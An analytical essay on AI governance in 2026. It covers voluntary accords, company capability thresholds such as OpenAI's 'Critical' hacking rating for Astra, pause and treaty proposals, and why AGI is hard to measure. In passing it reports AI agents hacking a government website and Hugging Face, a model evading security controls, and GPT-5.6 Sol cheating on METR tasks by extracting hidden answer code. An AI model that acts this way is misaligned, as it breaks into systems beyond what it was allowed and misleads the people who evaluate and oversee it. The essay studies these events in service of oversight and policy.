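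On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

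In a clause that closely matches the summer's incidents, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). None of the four commitments depends on when human-level AI arrives or on a system reaching a stated capability.

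Trump signed the accord about two weeks after he had called the threat to humanity a hoax, but a president can reject every forecast of superintelligence and still want AI companies to stop their agents from hacking other firms. The incidents allowed people who disagreed about the long-term danger to support the same modest step, which is what Nardo had hoped a target would do. The step was modest because the administration still preferred working with the companies to regulating them, as the vice president said that day.

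On the available record, the security incidents and the executives' warnings both influenced what governments did in September, and the incidents probably mattered more for the accord. Forecast dates may have had an indirect effect, since executives who expect AI to begin improving itself soon are more likely to issue warnings, and officials can be influenced by a date without citing it. But there is little evidence that a date led any of these governments to negotiate.

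### How accidents open political opportunities

Governments sometimes act suddenly on problems they have known about for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. A problem can worsen while nobody has a workable answer, and experts can spend years refining an answer that no politician wants. When something brings the three together, a "policy window" opens for a short time. A change of government can open one, as can an accident that makes a problem hard to ignore. People who have a proposal ready are in the best position to use the window.

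In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called an accident or disaster a focusing event if it is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible greater harm, and if the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. The July break-in fits this description reasonably well. It caused limited damage but suggested that worse was possible, and governments, companies and voters soon knew the same facts. This gave them something like common knowledge in the game theory sense, which a disputed forecast cannot provide.

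Oil spills were one of Birkland's cases. The US Congress had failed for well over a decade to agree on a general law about who should pay for them. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 18 months later. The law required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out older designs by 2015. The accident created the will to act, and legislators then used dates to set the pace of change for shipowners. Campaigners for AI deadlines have mostly tried to use dates to create the will to act in the first place.

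Accidents don't always have this effect. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more support for long-term safety policies than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes were organised and could press for specific measures. After hurricanes, politicians mostly discussed relief. So people who propose AI thresholds or red lines may have little effect at first, but their ideas could be available when an incident makes politicians look for an answer. The proposal to convene states at capability thresholds might be an example, although Stubb and Støre do not say where they found it.

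Governments that wait for accidents also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last one. The White House accord covers hacking because AI agents had hacked companies, but it has no specific commitment on AI that automates AI research, a prospect that worries many of the forecasters. An accident serious enough to bring about a binding treaty might also do irreparable damage.

The evidence that accidents caused governments to act also has problems. Between the Red Lines call and July 2026, governments held summits in Delhi, Évian and Geneva without agreeing on firm limits. They moved faster after July, but AI had also become more capable, and in June, before the Hugging Face attack, company leaders had begun calling for ways to slow down. The results were also mostly voluntary or preliminary. Four months is much less time than Congress needed to act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so a stronger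 response could still come, though attention could also fade.

The strongest government action of the summer had started even earlier, and neither a date nor the Hugging Face attack explains it. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting the most advanced AI models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined the model's capabilities.

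## What happens when an AI capability threshold is reached?

American officials restricted GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, not because of the date. People who set capability thresholds want to make such responses predictable by deciding in advance which capabilities call for which actions. AI companies have been setting these thresholds since 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

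### Twelve companies and their thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, and governments promised to work on common thresholds. The companies have made more progress. METR found that nine of the twelve policies published by December 2025 contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. Seven contained both, which a trigger for halting development requires. Amazon's and xAI's policies lacked halting conditions, and Nvidia's lacked thresholds.

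Thresholds also differ between companies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI's fixed comparison year is a sensible precaution, because a company that compared each new model only with those already on the market could release a series of slightly more dangerous models without any of them crossing the threshold.

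In the game of ten states, the threshold supported cooperation because everyone faced the same one. With AI, a model could cross one company's threshold but stay below another's, and each company judges its own models.

The European Union and California have attached legal duties to compute thresholds, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Some of these duties involve setting further thresholds. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to define measurable tiers for each serious risk they identify, including at least one above what the model can already do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that ignored its framework would break the law, but each developer writes its own. These provisions do not specify a capability at which developers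 must stop work.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework has two main levels for each kind of danger. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

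On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model.

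OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the system raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

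By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

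Two days later OpenAI released the model, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Other users got a more guarded version, whose safeguards could mistakenly block work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to stop the rest.

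The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model but does not prohibit its release. OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, chose the safeguards and then judged them good enough. It had a commercial interest in each decision, although it could have avoided a good deal of trouble by deciding that Astra fell just short.

The threshold seems to have changed what the company did. OpenAI tied the steps it took on 7 August directly to the threshold, and it says the tighter security caused great cost and delay to its research. This is better evidence of a change in behavior than exists for any forecast date. But the most dramatic step, a two-week pause in some of Astra's training, cannot be credited to the threshold alone. OpenAI says it paused this training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident in which Astra played no part. The company restarted its largest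 planned training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating.

### After the crossing

Astra's rating does not appear to have led to any joint government measure. The leaders who called for control of frontier models three weeks later pointed to the summer's break-ins. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described their call as one for binding safety measures, but the call itself was not binding.

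Emmanuel Macron then held a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed his Paris Call for AI Safety. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways of shutting their models down, and evaluators would publish non-sensitive results in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French Center for AI Safety, which had helped launch the appeal for red lines, complained that the text lacked any means of enforcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, which makes agreement easier but a common threshold less likely.

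No government had agreed to do anything when a company reported that its model had crossed a capability threshold. Governments could still have treated Astra's rating as the moment to act together, because OpenAI had published the threshold's definition and announced that Astra had crossed it.

### Promises that changed before anyone had to keep them

A company can change the conditions under which it has promised to pause AI development. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

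*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines a future crisis in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and finds that it can no longer show its next model to be safe. The new policy then requires Anthropic to delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. The delay can therefore last two months at most, and a company level with its rivals would not have to delay at all. In the story, the pause costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, or about $120 billion over 60 days. The figure is a guess, but it gives an idea of the pressure on whoever has to decide.

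One argument for the revision is that if the most cautious company stops while the others continue, a less cautious one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Anthropic's policy now openly reflects it. The company promises restraint when it has least to lose by holding back, so the promise is worth almost nothing in a close race, when cutting corners is probably most dangerous.

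Microsoft and OpenAI went further with their AGI clause. They gave an independent panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI, but six months later they changed the terms so that payments no longer depended on technological progress, which left the panel with little of consequence to decide. An expert panel can settle who judges whether a threshold has been crossed, but it can't stop the parties from removing the consequence of crossing it. A treaty among rival states would have weaker protection than this contract, which involved only two companies and which a court could enforce.

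A company could hold back more easily if other companies promised to do the same or a law required it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also asked Congress to make every developer observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, and to let the government halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

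The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has published its own progress on this measure so that others can compare.

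Perplexity is appealing because it is a number, but it does not measure whether a model can build a weapon or hide its intentions. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other tests too, and wants them to be allowed past the first threshold only if people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI complains that it keeps making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If that is the main obstacle, the companies are in something close to a coordination game, and a shared threshold could help. Their behaviour only partly supports this. Like the companies, students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments announced generous intentions before they played. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first appeal without a new law or real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs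 the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an attempt to write rules that only large companies can afford.

### Five proposals for a joint response

Several proposed responses are designed for more than one company or country to join. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers stop work together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, set out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in late 2024. A third proposal would have the United States pause for a month and host an international convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft agreement, which bans training above 10^24 operations. The most recent idea is the institution that Stubb,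 Støre and the other leaders asked UN members to explore.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Its developer, or an auditor that developers share | That developer pauses related work and tells the others, which also pause | Public pressure, a contract, the auditor or the law, depending on the version |
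| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Public AI safety institutes | Each signatory halts potentially unsafe training within its borders | Signatories check on one another |
| One-month convention | AI progress begins to accelerate explosively | A panel of experts, using benchmarks as a guide | The United States pauses frontier development and hosts treaty talks | Only countries that verifiably pause can send delegates |
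| MIRI's draft agreement | A developer plans a run above 10^22 or 10^24 operations | Inspectors and a technical body, under a council led by the United States and China | Approval and monitoring above 10^22, a ban above 10^24 | Sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption |
| The leaders' institution | Thresholds that states have yet to define | Undecided | States meet | None so far |

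Coordinated pausing requires the least from governments, and companies could start a voluntary version immediately. When one company reports that it has failed a test, they would all stop work and resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. However, competitors that agree to stop work may break competition law. The scheme also depends on a company reporting its own failure, knowing that its rivals will then demand to see the evidence.

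The Conditional AI Safety Treaty moves the decision to public institutes because they are independent of the companies, but they aren't independent of their governments. The proposal does not explain what would happen if the American institute found a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), a level taken from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such risks partly from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records for a system that does not exist yet, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly might approve very little.

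Supporters of the one-month convention want to turn a gradual change into an event that politicians can recognise. The convention would draft treaties on AI itself, new weapons, resources in space and the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. Because it would last only a month, a country more than a month ahead in AI would keep its lead. Delegates could use AI systems far better than today's to help deliberate.

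A month sounds like far too little time for a convention, because governments needed more than three years for the pandemic agreement and still left out the hardest part. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took about three weeks to write, but the two superpowers already wanted a limit, and the treaty took 16 years to enter into force. A convention could probably finish in a month only if diplomats had done most of the work beforehand. Supporters reply that planning a convention would give diplomats a reason to do that work. The American government would also have to keep a promise made by earlier administrations just when racing ahead looked most rewarding.

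The leaders' proposal is much easier to accept because it would trigger only a meeting. According to DCNews, their statement does not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Støre would also welcome action by the G7, or by the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, because those groups are more focused than the UN. Guterres supports the idea, and Hindustan Times reports that he wants it to build on existing international mechanisms. A standing agreement to meet would have been useful in September, when OpenAI announced that a threshold had been crossed and had no international body to report it to. States would still have to decide at the meeting what to do, as they did after WHO's declaration in January 2020.

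### A training run that passes the limit

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives the most detail on measurement and enforcement, so it is the easiest to use for tracing what happens when a threshold is crossed. A coalition led by the United States and China would first find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Any large group of chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The suggested limit outside such facilities is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

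Suppose a company in a member state gets permission to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, half the limit, on 2,000 of these chips. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^18 a second, and the run should end after 5.8 days.

On the seventh day, inspectors with continuous physical access to the site find that the chips are still training a model. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do part of the inspectors' work. The inspectors report to the technical body that coordinates verification. The American and Chinese governments may also learn of the overrun through their own intelligence services, whose independent checks the agreement would support. The run will pass 10^24 operations 11.6 days after it began, so the coalition has less than five days to stop it.

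The company might claim that it finished training on time and that the chips are now answering customers' questions, which the agreement allows. Monitors would have to distinguish training from answering questions, which Scher and colleagues treat as the starting point of chip monitoring. If the company's government supports its account, the dispute would presumably go to the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other in a dispute over a run in one of those countries.

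If the coalition decides that the company has broken the rules, the training has to stop. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could keep developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also look for new training methods, because the agreement restricts research that could make AI more capable without extra computation.

A data centre with 100,000 chips would pass 10^22 operations in a little over three minutes and 10^24 in under six hours. No council could meet that quickly, so inspectors would need the power to prevent an unapproved run from starting. Hidden chips are less worrying because, under the same assumptions, a secret group of 16 would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24.

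If the company's government refused to stop the run, the other members would start with diplomatic pressure, then move to economic sanctions and visa bans. They could cut off its supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. If this failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past action against states that broke arms control agreements. The recent attacks on Iran show how far such action can go.

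Such measures might work against most countries. If the United States or China refused, the agreement would lose one of the two governments it relies on for enforcement, and the strongest remaining threat would be that the other resumes training too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, if China abandoned the limit and the United States kept to it, the United States would have months to win China back before losing its lead. A clear measurement would remove any doubt that a breach had occurred, but both governments would still have to prefer the agreement to a race.

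Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that AI progress could make it less effective.

### Whether to stop now or at a threshold

By Nardo's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4, which came out in 2023, with about 28 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. Governments that adopted the limit would therefore stop the leading companies' main training runs immediately. Most other proposals set thresholds that developers have not yet reached, and would let them continue until they do.

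*AI pause the case for ASAP* argues against waiting until a pause becomes necessary, because nobody can stop at precisely the right moment. Governments need time to act, and AI keeps improving while they do. By the time everyone is confident that a model is dangerous, it is very late to begin. An early pause would also make later ones easier, because people would have seen that pausing was possible and built the means to do it.

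A future threshold also gives companies time to borrow, hire and buy chips so that they can get as far as possible before the stop. Nixon similarly told his agencies to complete their essential large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. As the threshold approaches, the parties also gain more from arguing about whether anyone has reached it. The end of the AGI clause and Anthropic's revised promise both support this objection, since in each case a company loosened its commitment while AI was becoming more capable.

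A government can be more willing to sign an agreement to stop at an AI threshold than to keep it once the threshold is reached. Suppose a country would lose 100 by stopping, and its government sees a one in five chance that AI will reach the threshold while it is in office. The expected loss from signing is only 20. If AI does reach the threshold, the loss from keeping the promise is the full 100, and a different government may be in office by then. Some governments sign agreements with distant thresholds partly because they expect never to reach them.

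People who prefer to wait expect better AI to help with safety research during a later pause, and some doubt that today's models are dangerous enough to justify one. They also fear that a pause with no visible benefit would turn the public against AI safety, and that governments will tolerate only a few months of pause in total, which would be wasted if used early. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions these assumptions, but neither side has much evidence so far. One commenter thought the best time for a pause was more than a year away. The commenter thought the main obstacle was that few people expect dangerous AI soon, and that governments could set up the systems needed for a pause without starting one.

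OpenAI showed in the summer that one company can stop part of its own work almost at once. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then took weeks to decide what could safely restart. OpenAI paused again in September after another model evaded its security controls. This fits the argument that a first pause makes the next one easier, but both pauses followed incidents, and a company with no earlier experience might have done the same.

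Getting every company in every country to stop is harder. The open letter of 2023 called for an immediate pause, and no major developer announced one. Even a willing company would need some time to halt its work safely, and a promise to stop "as soon as possible" lets each company wait for the others. A promise to stop on a set date, such as two weeks away, is easier to check. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop on a given day if OpenAI did too. That day would then be a focal point, as a capability threshold would be, even though nothing about the technology made either one special.

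A conditional agreement is a good answer for companies and governments that already want to stop but do not trust one another. It does not help with those that would rather win. An immediate stop does not help with them either, and it also asks them to give up their profits at once. It would be harder to obtain than a conditional agreement, though easier to keep.

Disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold are easier to reduce. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed its threshold, and it confirmed the crossing more than three weeks later. If a treaty worked the same way, a government that wanted its developer to continue would have to show that the model was below the threshold, and work would stop while the dispute lasted. There would also be more false alarms, and they would be common because the tests are imperfect.

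The choice of threshold matters at least as much. A threshold that developers will reach within months leaves less time for companies to stockpile or for a new government to reverse the policy, and a commitment to a modest first action is easier to keep. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has some of these advantages. It would begin whenever a developer finished training a new model, so nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and 90 days is half the lead that Scher and colleagues thought the United States had.

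## How precisely can human-level AI be defined and dated?

Amodei's proposed wait avoids arguments over what a model can do, but most other proposals depend on settling them. Human-level AI is the best-known threshold and probably the hardest to define, because the people who test for it disagree even about existing models.

### One system, several definitions

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that designs tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A bright teenager meets the first definition but not the second, because teenagers do not outperform adults at most paid jobs.

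AI models can be split in the same way. ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions it needs to work out the rules and win. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. By that measure, it learns more efficiently than people. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

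A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did less well at office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, so this doesn't show how the models would do across the economy. Even so, these models might fall under a treaty on AI that can learn like a person but not under one on AI that can replace an employee.

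The forecasting website Metaculus uses lists of tests instead of general definitions. To count as "weakly general" AI in its forecasting question, a single system must pass for human in conversation (a form of the Turing test), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Critics point out that a company could train one model for exactly these tasks, since the rules require a unified system but do not forbid special training. Defenders reply that any single system able to do all four could do much else. None of the tests measures whether AI can do AI research, the ability that most worries many of the people who quote the forecast. A government with that worry would do better to define its threshold by research ability, without using the term AGI.

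### When a scoring rule decides

Suppose a treaty took effect when a model reached a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. This horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which the model's estimated success rate is 50%. METR estimates it by testing the model on many software tasks and fitting a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

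In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capabilities depended on how it scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over the 40-hour line? |
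|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Agreeing on a scoring rule in advance would settle which row applies, but 40 hours would still be at the very edge of the first interval and well inside the second.

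In a treaty, the usual rule of counting every cheat as a failure would also let a model stay below the threshold by cheating more. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule probably understates what it can do, while counting every cheat as a success probably overstates it. METR adds that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer or government that wanted a particular result could use the wording to push the result in that direction.

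A model's ability is hard to measure even when the model behaves honestly. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. In January, METR acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Two months later, it described correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower a model's result from 48 hours to 38.4, and the treaty would no longer cover it.

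The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a model which fails half the time is not reliable, and that METR's tasks cover only software. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only about four hours for 80%. The reliability objection is strong for a treaty on AI replacing workers but weaker for one on hacking, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

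### Newer tests, older problems

METR responded to these problems by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The best models of late 2026 would therefore be almost exactly at the imaginary treaty's threshold.

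These models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year ago.

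Results from inside AI companies are lower still. In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Russian technology site iXBT covered the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the success rate keeps changing with task length at the same pace, it would be 50% for tasks of a little over two hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, and the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. On OpenAI's own tasks, its best agents would therefore fall short of a 40-hour threshold by a factor of nearly 20, although they would be near it on METR's tasks.

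Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at 80% success. He estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. One reason is that METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Another is that most of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, which Witkin's *Against the METR graph* considers unrealistic. Witkin also criticizes METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. But company data can mislead too, because employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, while the tasks in a fixed test stay the same. Neither figure is definitive, so a treaty would have to specify whose working time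 it uses as the measure.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a simpler example. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps. A treaty that applied to models scoring above 80% would cover Astra with the second harness but not the first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher score and said that the model "saturates" the test. Many news outlets then compared 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness and should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site did this too. Reporting Astra's score to a tenth of a point was false precision, because the choice of harness changed it by 37 points.

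The disputes look smaller when converted into time. The highest and lowest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, governments using the most lenient and the strictest rules would act about 16 months apart. That gap matters a great deal if dangerous AI is two years away, but much less if it is twenty. But the conversion works only while the trend holds, and Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's tests would suggest.

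### Compute thresholds that age

The faster training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, the faster a fixed compute threshold loosens. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10^25 operations now will take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years.

Published estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance is falling. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed for one level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that it was falling about fourfold a year. Aaron Scher, who worked on MIRI's draft agreement, argued later that year that it might be falling 60-fold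 a year for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^25 operations becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| An intermediate rate | 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Scher | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 |

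The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer who is catching up can use better data and learn from the answers of stronger models, so matching a capability takes fewer resources than achieving it first. Rates as high as 60 are also based on a short period and may not last. But catching up is the relevant case for a treaty, because the threshold is meant to stop anyone from repeating what the leaders have done.

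The rate of algorithmic progress also determines how easily someone could hide a training run. Under the same assumptions about chip speed, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years those chips could match the result in about 18 months. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, it would take less than four days. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

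Even MIRI's strict limit on training compute has probably loosened in effect, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a given model. If Nardo's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right and the amount needed has since fallen by a factor of three a year, a developer could have trained an equivalent model within that limit by the spring of 2026. At the same rate of improvement, the 58% annual growth in compute that Nardo's own target permits would also have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.75 each year with unchanged methods.

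### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecast dates for human-level AI now range from this winter to the next century, and much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, the corresponding date was 2116. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, even though an occupation is a set of tasks.

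| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the four tests for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
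| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts typically gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a minister who reads the date as an even chance slightly overestimates the odds.

Company leaders tend to give earlier dates, but for different capabilities. Hassabis gives 2030 for AGI. Anthropic gave late 2026 or early 2027 for "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal, and the company's own spending can affect whether it meets that goal.

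The forecasts have also moved, both earlier and later. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues a year earlier had put the event later forecast for 2047 at 2060, so a government that planned around the 2060 date would have lost 13 years of preparation time within a year. On Metaculus, the middle estimate for the harder set of tests was about 50 years away in 2020. It had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024, but was slightly later by July 2026. Kokotajlo's own middle estimate was already 2028 when he published *AI 2027*. He moved it to around 2030 later in 2025, then brought it forward in the spring of 2026.

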